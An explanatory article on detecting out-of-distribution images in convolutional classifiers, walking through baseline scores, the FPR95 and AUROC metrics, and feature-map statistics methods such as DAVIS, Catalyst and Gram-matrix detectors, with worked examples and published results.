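# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Images from Spatial Structure in Convolutional Classifiers

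## How a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and many of these are convolutional networks, which learn from labelled example pictures by passing small filters over them. Pictures from the same source as those examples are in-distribution (ID), and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising pictures from a different source. The task matters because an ordinary classifier must choose a class from its list even when none fits. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) gives the example of a phone app for dog breeds that could label a sofa "Bull Terrier" with high confidence.

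Some detectors try to catch such errors using spatial structure, meaning how neighbouring pixels, parts of an object, or an object and its background relate to each other.

### One image through the classifier

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. The first convolutional layer slides filters over this grid. Each filter is a small block of learned weights, often three positions wide and three high. At each position in the grid, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Each filter produces one grid of responses, called a feature map, which forms one channel of the layer's output. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's feature maps, so a single value deep in the network depends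 on a large patch of the photograph.

By the last convolutional layer the photograph may have become 2,048 feature maps of seven by seven positions, the size that *Wise-SrNet* (2021) takes as its example. Most classifiers now apply global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map by the mean of its 49 values. That turns 100,352 numbers into a vector of 2,048. A final linear layer converts this vector into one score per class, the logit f_k for class k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

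p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The sum runs over all known classes, so the probabilities add up to one. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the same pipeline in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The last layer is linear, so averaging the 49 positions and then scoring the average gives the same logits as scoring each position separately and averaging the scores. Each class score is therefore the mean of 49 local scores and does not depend on where the high ones are. Ye and colleagues use these local scores to find the parts of a training image that give little support to its correct label, which they treat as background.

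### Why a novel object can receive a confident label

Softmax compares the known classes only with one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on trucks and cars may confidently label a dog "truck" if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match something in the dog. Training gave the network no reason to learn what separates dogs from vehicles. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The feature vectors of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a detector based on distance between features did barely better than chance.

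The exponential in the softmax formula makes matters worse, because it turns modest leads into near-certainty. With ten classes, a top logit five points above each of the nine others already yields a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. (That network was fully connected, not convolutional, though the softmax step is identical.)

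Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a related theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, a ReLU network, including a convolutional one, eventually behaves like a linear function of that factor. The logits then grow at different constant rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the top probability approaches one. Hein and colleagues note that the result does not directly apply to images, since pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem explains why nothing in the architecture prevents overconfidence, but it does not explain the sofa example.

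The sofa may be better explained by Dietterich and Guyer's Familiarity Hypothesis, which *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises. It holds that scores of this kind detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A novel object therefore passes as familiar whenever it activates enough familiar features, and a known object can be rejected as unfamiliar when part of it is hidden. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that small learned weights dampen features that help little in telling the known classes apart, and that some of the dampened information would have exposed an unknown class. Backgrounds can also make an unfamiliar image seem familiar. Ye and colleagues observe that training photographs of birds and butterflies often contain branches and flowers, as do many OOD photographs of natural scenes,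 so a network that relies on foliage may respond strongly to a picture with no bird in it.

### A score and a threshold

A detector computes an OOD score S(x) for each image x and compares it with a threshold λ. It accepts the image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar image. Three baseline scores are common in the field. All three are post-hoc, meaning they use the trained classifier without retraining it or adding a second model.

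The oldest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

S(x) = max_k p_k

It rests on their finding that OOD images, even when they receive high probabilities, tend to receive lower ones than ID images do.

The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It keeps the logits and skips the division:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

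Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, at the usual temperature of one. The division matters because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4, with 99.95% for the top class, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern with a CIFAR-10 photograph, from the training source, and a picture of a house number, from elsewhere. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

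The third baseline leaves the class scores aside and asks how far the image lies from the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the feature vector after GAP, divide it by its length to get z, and do the same for every training image. They then sort the training vectors by Euclidean distance from z and use the k-th nearest, z_(k):

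S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they set k to 50. They consider the division by length essential because they found that plain distances between a standard classifier's features did not work well.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates the two kinds of image. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Papers from 2026 still use the same definitions as *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017).

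Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty ID images score 3 and every whole number from 6 to 24, while five OOD images score 1, 2, 4, 7.5 and 10.5. A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, or 95%. Two of the five OOD images also score above 6, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible ID and OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The five OOD images score below 20, 20, 19, 17 and 14 ID images, which adds up to 90 pairs, so AUROC is 90%.

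If the ID image that scored 6 scored 1.5 instead, the threshold would drop to 3, three OOD images would get through instead of two, and FPR95 would rise to 60%. AUROC would fall only from 90% to 88%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few least typical ID images, and a detector can have a respectable AUROC while still letting through a large share of OOD images.

Published results have the same character. Sun and colleagues ran all three baselines on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged over five sets of OOD images:

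| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.67% | 90.86% |
| Energy | 38.02% | 93.05% |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.15% | 94.55% |

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when the classifier has more classes. Li and colleagues used the thousand classes of ImageNet as in-distribution data and measured an average FPR95 above 60% for scores computed from logits. The average covered fourteen models, only some of them convolutional.

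### Spatial correlation

None of the three baselines measures how values at different positions relate to each other. The simplest quantity that does is the correlation between positions a distance d apart:

ρ(d) = E[(x_u − m)(x_{u+d} − m)] / variance

Here x_u is the value at position u, m is the mean over the image, and E averages over all pairs of positions a distance d apart. The result is positive when the two values in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the mean, and negative when they tend to lie on opposite sides.

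Two rows of eight black and white pixels, 11110000 and 10101010, have identical histograms (the counts of each value) because each has four ones and four zeros. Both have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The correlation between adjacent pixels, ρ(1), is their average covariance divided by the variance, where a matching pair contributes +0.25 to the covariance and a mismatching pair −0.25. Of the seven adjacent pairs in the first row, six match and one doesn't, so ρ(1) = (6 − 1)/7 = 5/7. All seven pairs in the second row mismatch, so ρ(1) = −1. At distance two, the correlations are 1/3 and +1. For rows like these, half black and half white, the correlation is the share of matching pairs minus the share of mismatching ones. *Systematic Differences Between Perceptually Relevant Image Statistics*, a comparison of brain scans with natural photographs, defines its two-pixel statistics this way.

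Photographs resemble the first row far more than the second. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, explain why with a model by the physicist Daniel Ruderman. In the model, cardboard shapes, each painted its own shade of grey, fall at random on a plane and overlap. Two points have the same shade if they lie on the same shape and unrelated shades otherwise, so the correlation at any distance is proportional to the chance that both points lie on one shape. Because objects come in many apparent sizes, the correlation fades slowly with distance. *Design of a Trichromatic Cone Array*, a study of colour receptors in the eye, measured positive correlations between points half an image apart.

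Batterman and Woodward argue, however, that pairwise correlations can indicate whether two pixels belong to the same object but cannot tell a dog from a cat, which requires the joint behaviour of three or more pixels. Lines, corners and edges also belong to these higher-order statistics, according to *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images*. A detector that computes only ρ(d) will therefore miss much of what people mean by the structure of an image.

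Spatial structure can be divided into three scales. Texture is the relation between neighbouring pixels, as in fur or brick. Shape is the arrangement of parts, such as a head above a body. Context is the pairing of an object with its background, such as a boat with water. An OOD image can be unusual at only one of these scales. Liang and colleagues made two versions of the same OOD photographs, one by cutting out small patches, which keeps local detail but loses most of the layout, and one by shrinking the whole picture, which keeps the layout. For a convolutional DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 67.8% on TinyImageNet patches and 82.2% on the shrunken versions. Shrinking changes both sharpness and layout, so the gap does not isolate the effect of either.

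### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Suppose now that 11110000 and 10101010 are feature maps instead of rows of pixels. Both have mean 0.5, maximum 1 and standard deviation 0.5. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) builds its detector from these three statistics, which are all permutation-invariant, so shuffling the positions in a map doesn't change them. The baseline scores also ignore how values are arranged in the last feature maps, since each score starts from the channel means that GAP supplies.

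Such scores can still reflect how the image is arranged. Consider the two rows as pixels again, with a filter that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour and sets negative results to zero. The row 11110000 becomes 0001000, with mean 1/7, and the row 10101010 becomes 1010101, with mean 4/7. The mean now separates two rows with the same histogram because the filter compared neighbours before the averaging. The mean does not record where the edge is, so 11000000 also gives 1/7. Permutation-invariant statistics can therefore respond to texture, and to as much of a shape as fits inside the image patch behind one deep feature value, but they are weakest on the relations between distant patches.

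Convolutional networks retain some information even about location, although a filter's response depends on the content beneath it and appears to carry no information about where that content is. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in commonly used networks. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that such information can survive global average pooling (GAP), because position affects which channels respond.

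### Novel classes and corruptions

"Out-of-distribution" covers two different situations. In the first, the image shows a novel class, an object absent from the training labels, so every label the classifier can assign is wrong. The sofa is a far-OOD case because it is plainly unlike the training images; an unlisted breed of dog would be near-OOD and usually harder to detect. In the second situation, the image shows a known class altered by a corruption such as noise, blur or compression, and the classifier may well still label it correctly.

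Techapanurak and Okatani illustrate the second situation with an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages. The operator needs to know whether the classifier remains accurate, and can assess this using many recent images together rather than one at a time. Li and colleagues add that designers build classifiers to give stable predictions under such mild changes, which makes the predictions poor indicators that the images have changed. Whether a detector should flag a corrupted image depends on its purpose. A flag helps an operator decide when to replace the camera, but someone who needs the object identified would rather have the label, provided it is correct.

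## Statistics taken from feature maps before averaging

Global average pooling keeps one number per feature map, and very different maps can share that number. For example, the four-position maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have mean 1, so the final layer of the classifier receives the same value from each. Their maxima are 4 and 1, and their standard deviations are 1.73 and 0. The first map could come from a channel that detected its pattern in one place, and the second from a channel that responded weakly everywhere.

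In real networks, feature maps with the same mean can have different maxima. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show two maps from one DenseNet channel, one for an ID image and one for an OOD image, that both average 1.15. The ID map has a small region of very high values, while the OOD map has only weak activity. When they compared CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of textures at the same mean activation, the photographs had clearly higher maxima in this channel and in most others. Their explanation is that training turns each channel into a detector for some pattern in the training images, so a familiar image contains the pattern and produces strong responses at a few positions, while an unfamiliar one mostly produces noise.

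If that is right, using the feature maps from just before the network averages them should improve detection. Four recent post-hoc detectors take this approach.

### Two forerunners from 2024

Neural Activation Prior, the method of Wan and colleagues, compares each channel's maximum with its mean:

S_NAP(x) = (1/C) Σ_j ( max_j / (mean_j + ε) )²

Here C is the number of channels, and ε, which the researchers set to 1, prevents division by numbers close to zero. The map (4, 0, 0, 0) contributes (4/2)² = 4 to the sum, and (1, 1, 1, 1) contributes (1/2)² = 0.25. The method then raises this score and the energy score to powers that set their weights, and multiplies the results. To choose the weighting, the researchers made noisy and blurred copies of ID images and treated them as OOD.

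Wan and colleagues tested the combination on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, with four collections of novel classes as OOD images. Average FPR95 fell from 62.39% for energy alone to 34.12%. It fell most on textures, from 58.05% to 11.74%, and much less on Places, a collection of scenes, from 69.37% to 55.17%. They suspect that a texture produces weak activity over the whole map, which averages to about the same value as one strong local response.

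They also adapted the method to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how much weight to give each. These attention weights always sum to one, so their mean is fixed and the score reduces to their maximum. Average FPR95 fell from 67.40% to 59.85%, a smaller improvement than on the convolutional network.

*CORES*, by Tang, Hou and colleagues, takes the highest positive and lowest negative response in each channel, reading the map before ReLU removes the negative values. It measures how far and how often these extremes pass two thresholds, then multiplies the four resulting quantities. The score uses only channels strongly linked to the prediction. To find them, the method starts from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes and follows the weights backwards through four or five layers, keeping about a fifth of the channels at each end.

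On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CORES reached an average FPR95 of 5.09%, against 25.06% for the best of seven earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on networks trained on ImageNet, with 31.89% against 37.63% on VGG-16 and 45.69% against 47.08% on SqueezeNet. Tang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as a reduction of 19.97%, meaning percentage points. Relative to the best earlier method's FPR95, the reduction is 80%. The headline figures for DAVIS and Catalyst, discussed below, are also relative reductions.

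### DAVIS step by step

DAVIS, which Hassan and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces the feature vector itself and leaves the rest of the detector as it was. From each channel's mean μ, standard deviation σ and maximum m, it builds one of two vectors:

h(x) = μ(x) + γσ(x)

h(x) = m(x)

Each channel's mean can be replaced by its maximum or by its mean plus γ times its standard deviation. Either way, the vector still has one entry per channel, so the trained final layer can be used unchanged. For example, the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have mean 1, but their maximums are 4 and 1. With γ = 2, the mean plus γ standard deviations is 1 + 2 × 1.73 = 4.46 for the first map and 1 for the second.

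For the energy score, DAVIS multiplies the new vector by the final layer's weights W and adds its biases b, which gives a modified set of logits:

f(x) = Wᵀh(x) + b

The energy formula then applies to these logits as before. The nearest-neighbour score uses the new vector directly, without logits, and here averages the distances to the k closest training images. The label for an accepted image still comes from the ordinary pooled vector, so classification accuracy stays the same. The extra computation on a ResNet-50 is below 0.1%.

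The constant γ sets the weight of the standard deviation. Since a detector's designer cannot know which unfamiliar images will appear, Hassan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to ID validation images, use these as stand-ins for OOD images, and pick the γ that works best. They chose 3 for all networks trained on CIFAR, 0.5 for ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet on ImageNet, and 2 for three newer designs. The γ that works best on noisy images may not work best on novel classes. On small images, though, the exact value mattered little. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of the energy score was 35.61% with γ = 0, 24.32% with γ = 1, 21.09% with γ = 3 and 20.48% with γ = 4.

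The final layer learned its weights for means and has never received a maximum, so it is not obvious that other statistics should work. Hassan and colleagues offer a proof based on their observation that ID images have higher means, maxima and standard deviations than OOD images in most channels. Adding σ to μ therefore widens the gap between ID and OOD images, and the weights pass the wider gap on to the logits, provided that the weights for each class sum to zero or more.

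The proof is not enough to justify DAVIS, so the case for the method has to rest on measurements. The proof assumes that the extra gap is equal in every channel, but in a real network a class may have negative weights in the channels where the gap is largest. The paper also remarks that adding a constant to all the weights can always satisfy the proof's condition on them without changing the class probabilities. But this does change the energy score, because it raises every logit by an amount that differs from image to image. Finally, a wider gap between two averages need not mean that the scores overlap less. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, makes the gap ten times wider but leaves FPR95 and AUROC unchanged.

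### Results by network and dataset

Hassan and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet. Five are convolutional, and the sixth, Swin-B, is a transformer that also averages over a grid of positions. The OOD images came from five collections of novel classes: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The table below gives the average FPR95.

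DAVIS needs a second method to turn its vector into a score. That method is nearest neighbours on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and SCALE on the other four networks. SCALE multiplies the feature vector by a factor that depends on the image and then computes the energy. The other earlier methods in the table are also post-hoc. GEN uses softmax probabilities, CARef uses class-specific features, ReAct caps unusually large channel values, and ASH-S removes small channel values and enlarges the rest.

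| Network | Best earlier method | DAVIS, μ + γσ | DAVIS, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 49.62% (GEN) | 37.17% | 66.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.97% (CARef) | 39.43% | 80.67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 59.11% (ReAct) | 46.99% | 55.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.76% (SCALE) | 22.80% | 25.12% |
| DenseNet-121 | 32.33% (ASH-S) | 30.27% | 29.66% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 36.92% (SCALE) | 34.82% | 33.49% |

DAVIS with μ + γσ beats the best earlier method in every row. With the maximum instead, it does so in only three rows and is far worse on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

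The paper's headline reduction of 25.09% for Swin-B is relative. The drop from 49.62% to 37.17% is about 12 percentage points. Some of the other headline figures differ slightly from the tables. The introduction gives reductions of 16.53% for ConvNeXt-B and 7.96% for ResNet-50, but the table entries work out to 16.05% and 7.92%. For EfficientNet-B0, the text gives 20.05%, but the entries work out to 20.50%. These differences are too small to affect any ranking.

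Hassan and colleagues report DAVIS's results with the best partner they found for each network. This somewhat overstates how well it would do in practice, since someone deploying a detector has to choose a partner without seeing the test results. The table also omits AdaSCALE, a refinement of SCALE that adapts to each image. On ResNet-50, over four of the five collections, AdaSCALE's published FPR95 is 17.86%, against 22.38% for DAVIS.

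The averages also hide large differences between collections. On Swin-B, DAVIS accepts 17.71% of the textures, compared with 49.93% for GEN, and 16.01% of the iNaturalist images, compared with 32.94%. But DAVIS accepts more of the scene images than GEN does, with 66.20% against 59.95% on Places and 59.23% against 56.61% on SUN.

Near-OOD images, which lie closer to the ImageNet classes, remain hard to detect. On three collections of such images ("Tests on classes absent from training" covers their design), DAVIS with μ + γσ lowered average FPR95 from 79.21% to 58.99% on Swin-B and from 80.22% to 70.59% on ConvNeXt-B. On ResNet-50 the paper's headline gain is only 2.56%. Its table shows a slightly smaller relative reduction of 2.40%, from 78.21% for SCALE to 76.33%, and the best earlier method in the table was ASH-S, at 77.95%. With ResNet-50, the detector still accepts about three quarters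 of the near-OOD images.

The gains are larger on CIFAR, where the maximum often does well. In these tests, DAVIS is combined with DICE, which keeps only the final-layer weights that contribute most to each class. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best average from an earlier method was 21.74%, while DAVIS reached 13.49% with μ + γσ and 10.46% with the maximum. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 48.10%, 36.19% and 33.38%. But the maximum is not reliable on small images. On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 38.32%, worse than ASH-S at 36.66%, while μ + γσ scored 33.04%.

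### Why the network matters

Since the partner changes from one network to the next, the first table cannot show what the new vector contributes on its own. An appendix to the DAVIS paper does, by giving FPR95 for each partner with and without it:

| Network and partner | Ordinary mean | μ + γσ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy | 59.14% | 43.12% | 42.92% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 64.18% | 48.27% | 48.76% |
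| ResNet-50, SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% | 25.12% |
| ConvNeXt-B, energy | 50.31% | 50.77% | 75.11% |
| ConvNeXt-B, nearest neighbours | 67.21% | 39.43% | 80.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B, SCALE | 48.97% | 76.43% | 90.80% |

On ResNet-50, both vectors improve energy and nearest neighbours by about 16 points but make little difference to SCALE, which was already strong. (Another table in the paper lists the same energy results for ResNet-50 under γ = 2, although the paper gives 0.5 as the setting for that network.) On ConvNeXt-B, adding the standard deviation greatly improves nearest neighbours, does not improve energy and makes SCALE much worse, while adding the maximum makes all three worse. Both networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so neither the type of network nor the training data explains the difference.

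Hassan and colleagues point to two changes in newer networks. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with statistics from the training data, and ReLU, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B use layer normalisation, which rescales each image by its own statistics, and a smoother activation function that leaves fewer exact zeros. Several older detectors that trim or rescale the feature vector do badly on these newer networks.

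Their own experiment makes it unlikely that the activation function caused the maximum to fail. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ReLU and with three smoother functions. The maximum with DICE as partner scored 33.38% with ReLU and between 34.06% and 36.24% with the others, better than every earlier method in each case. On EfficientNet-B0, which also has a smooth activation function, the maximum lowered the FPR95 of plain energy from 81.49% to 57.00% over four collections. Normalisation could still be the cause, as could anything else that distinguishes ConvNeXt-B from a ResNet, but the researchers did not vary normalisation separately. For now, anyone using one of these vectors on a new network has to test it there.

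### Catalyst

A month after DAVIS, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, put the same three channel statistics to a different use. Catalyst leaves the feature vector alone and rescales the finished score. It picks one statistic, the mean, standard deviation or maximum, caps each channel's value at a threshold c, and adds up the results over all n channels:

γ(x) = Σ_j min(s_j(x), c)

S_new(x) = γ(x) × S(x)

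Here s_j is the chosen statistic for channel j. This γ is computed separately for each image and is unrelated to the fixed γ of DAVIS. The cap stops a few extreme channels from dominating the sum, a known problem with OOD images. The researchers set the cap at a percentile of the values seen in ID images and tune that percentile on noisy copies of those images, as for DAVIS.

Suppose two images both have an energy score of 7 in a hypothetical network with three channels and a cap of 5. If the first image's channel maxima are 4, 1 and 9, its factor is 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 and its new score is 70. If the second image's are 1, 1 and 2, its factor is 4 and its new score is 28. Multiplying by the factor gives familiar images higher scores than unfamiliar ones with the same original score, as long as that score is positive and familiar images have the larger factors.

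Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst on convolutional networks only, again with novel classes as OOD images. It performed best when combined with ReAct. On ResNet-50, average FPR95 over four collections was 17.02%, compared with 21.89% for SCALE, the best earlier method. Here the table supports the paper's headline figure, a relative reduction of 22.25%.

Surprisingly, the 17.02% comes from the mean, which pooling keeps. The standard deviation and the maximum did slightly worse, at 17.46% and 17.64%. So this result cannot be evidence that averaging discarded useful information. The factor based on the mean summarizes the pooled vector differently from the energy score: it weights every channel equally, while the energy score weights channels by their importance to each class.

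How much the discarded statistics add depends on the dataset and the network. The figures below are FPR95 for the energy score, alone and with each version of Catalyst:

| Network and training source | Energy alone | With mean | With standard deviation | With maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.50% | 24.85% | 17.72% | 16.59% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.21% | 52.93% | 46.29% | 45.96% |
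| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.48% | 28.42% | 29.75% | 29.89% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 58.87% | 36.71% | 33.63% | 33.15% |

On CIFAR-10, the mean accounts for a little over half of the best improvement, and getting the rest requires reading the feature maps before pooling. On ResNet-50, the mean alone does better than either alternative.

Hassan and colleagues also used the factor alone as a score. With the standard deviation or the maximum, it beat the energy score on both CIFAR and ImageNet, although it does not use the image's likely class. Strong activity in the last feature maps apparently indicates that an image is familiar, whatever its class. The same sum from the first three stages of ResNet-50 separated ID from OOD images poorly, presumably because edges and simple textures occur in both. Catalyst improved only marginally on SCALE in the near-OOD task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

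### Spread and layout

The DAVIS paper describes what pooling discards as "discriminative spatial statistics". The statistics are spatial in the sense that they summarise values over positions. They do not record which positions those are. Consider two feature maps of four by four positions:

```
Clustered        Scattered

0 0 0 0          0 4 0 0
0 4 4 0          0 0 0 4
0 4 4 0          4 0 0 0
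0 0 0 0          0 0 4 0
```

Both maps have four cells with value 4 and twelve zeros. Each therefore has mean 1, maximum 4 and standard deviation 1.73, so DAVIS uses the same number for both, whatever γ is, and Catalyst computes the same factor. The ratio in Neural Activation Prior and the extremes that CORES uses are also identical, because all these quantities are permutation-invariant.

The correlation between adjacent positions, ρ(1), does differ between the clustered and scattered maps. A four-by-four grid has 24 pairs of adjacent cells. Subtracting the mean gives active cells a value of 3 and inactive cells a value of −1, so a pair of active cells contributes 9, a mixed pair −3 and a pair of inactive cells 1. The clustered map has 4 active pairs, 8 mixed pairs and 12 inactive pairs, so its contributions sum to 24. Dividing this sum by the 24 pairs and by the variance of 3 gives ρ(1)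 = 1/3. The scattered map has no active pairs, 12 mixed pairs and 12 inactive pairs, so its sum is −24 and ρ(1) = −1/3.

The four methods measure how strong the responses are and how unevenly they are spread, which fits the pattern of results. With the energy score on ResNet-50, the μ + γσ vector cut the FPR95 on Textures from 52.43% to 21.13%, but only from 65.99% to 64.06% on Places, where AUROC fell from 83.96% to 82.55%. A texture tends to fill a map evenly. An unfamiliar street or kitchen contains distinct objects that can produce peaks much as familiar ones do, and the height of a peak does not show that the objects are arranged unusually.

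Hassan and colleagues also tried replacing the mean with each map's median or its entropy, which is low when a few positions hold most of the response, but rejected both. Both performed very poorly with the energy score. On EfficientNet-B0, the median had an AUROC of 13.57%. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the score consistently ranks images in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would give 86.43%, well above the mean's 74.87% and close to the 87.39% of μ + 2σ. The researchers note that OOD images tended to have higher medians and entropies than ID images, as one would expect if OOD images produce more evenly spread responses.

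The four methods' scores also don't capture how the activations of different channels line up in space. Suppose one channel responds to eyes and another to beaks. Shuffling the positions in each map differently leaves every statistic that the methods use unchanged, even though the eye and beak no longer sit together on one head. Detecting this change requires comparing channels with each other, as Gram matrices do.

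## Correlations between feature channels

Suppose a bird photograph passes through a layer whose feature maps have only four positions, and one channel responds to eyes and another to beaks. Flattening a map means writing its values in a single row. The table shows three arrangements of the same responses:

| Arrangement | Eye channel | Beak channel | Eye × eye | Eye × beak | Beak × beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
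| Together, first position | 4 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Apart | 4 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Together, last position | 0 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Each channel has the same mean, maximum and standard deviation in all three rows. Each of the last three columns shows the result of multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products. The eye × beak sum drops from 8 to 0 when the two responses separate.

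A Gram matrix contains these sums for every pair of channels in a layer. If each row of F is one flattened map, the matrix is G = FFᵀ. It records which channels are active at the same place but not where, so the first and third arrangements give the same matrix. Shuffling the positions of every map in the same way leaves G unchanged. A Gram matrix therefore does not measure spatial correlation in the sense of ρ(d), which compares values at different positions.

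This makes the Gram matrix a good description of texture. A brick wall keeps its texture when the camera moves half a brick sideways, because mortar lines and rough surfaces still occur in the same combinations. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of another picture use Gram matrices to capture textures and patterns. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) adapted Gram matrices for OOD detection.

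### From the matrix to a score

Their detector is post-hoc. It computes ten versions of the matrix in each layer, for p from 1 to 10:

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ(Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The powers and the root apply to each entry separately. Sastry and Oore added the higher orders because many tiny activations could add up to a normal-looking total. For example, an eye row of 2 2 2 2 and a beak row of 1 1 1 1 also give an eye × beak entry of 8 at order 1. At order 10 that entry falls to 2.3, but the single strong coincidence in the first table still gives 8.

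The rest of the method has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and group them by predicted class.
2. For each class, layer and order, store the smallest and largest value of every matrix entry.
3. Classify the test image and compare its entries with the ranges for the predicted class. An entry v inside its range counts as 0. Below the range it counts as (min − v)/|min|, and above it as (v − max)/|max|.
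4. Add up these deviations over all entries and orders to get a total δ_l for each layer l.
5. Divide each layer's total by its average over held-out ID images, and add up the layers.

With the sign reversed so that familiar images score higher, the OOD score is:

S(x) = −Σ_l δ_l(x) / E[δ_l]

If the eye × beak entry ranged from 5 to 12 for training images classified as birds, a value of 8 would add nothing to the deviation. A value of 0 would add (5 − 0)/5 = 1, and a value of 18 would add (18 − 12)/12 = 0.5. An image can therefore have a high deviation because its parts appear in unusual combinations for its predicted class, even if each part is familiar.

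A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries per order, so Sastry and Oore used the 512 row sums instead, which changed their results by less than 0.5%. However, the score then measures something different. At order 1, a row sum multiplies a channel's response at each position by the total response of all channels there. It shows whether the channel fires where the layer is active, but not which other channel it fires with.

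### The original results

Sastry and Oore tested two convolutional networks, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The OOD images came from other collections, mostly with novel classes. The strongest earlier method used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from a class average relative to their usual spread. These are some of the ResNet-34 results, converted to FPR95:

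| Training source | OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 50.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.5% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 81.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 1.6% | 14.2% |

The comparison gave the Mahalanobis detector an advantage, because the researchers tuned it on a sample of the same OOD images used to test it. By Sastry and Oore's count, the Gram detector, which used no OOD images for tuning, still beat all its competitors in 15 of 24 combinations of network, training source and OOD source, and matched the best in six.

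The very low error rates on scenes should be treated with some caution because the scenes were large photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, also tested crops from LSUN. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector's FPR95 was 2.8% on shrunken scenes but 39.5% on crops, while that of maximum softmax probability fell from 83.3% to 71.6%. The Gram detector may owe part of its success to fine detail that shrinking alters, although crops also show different content from whole scenes, which could explain some of the difference.

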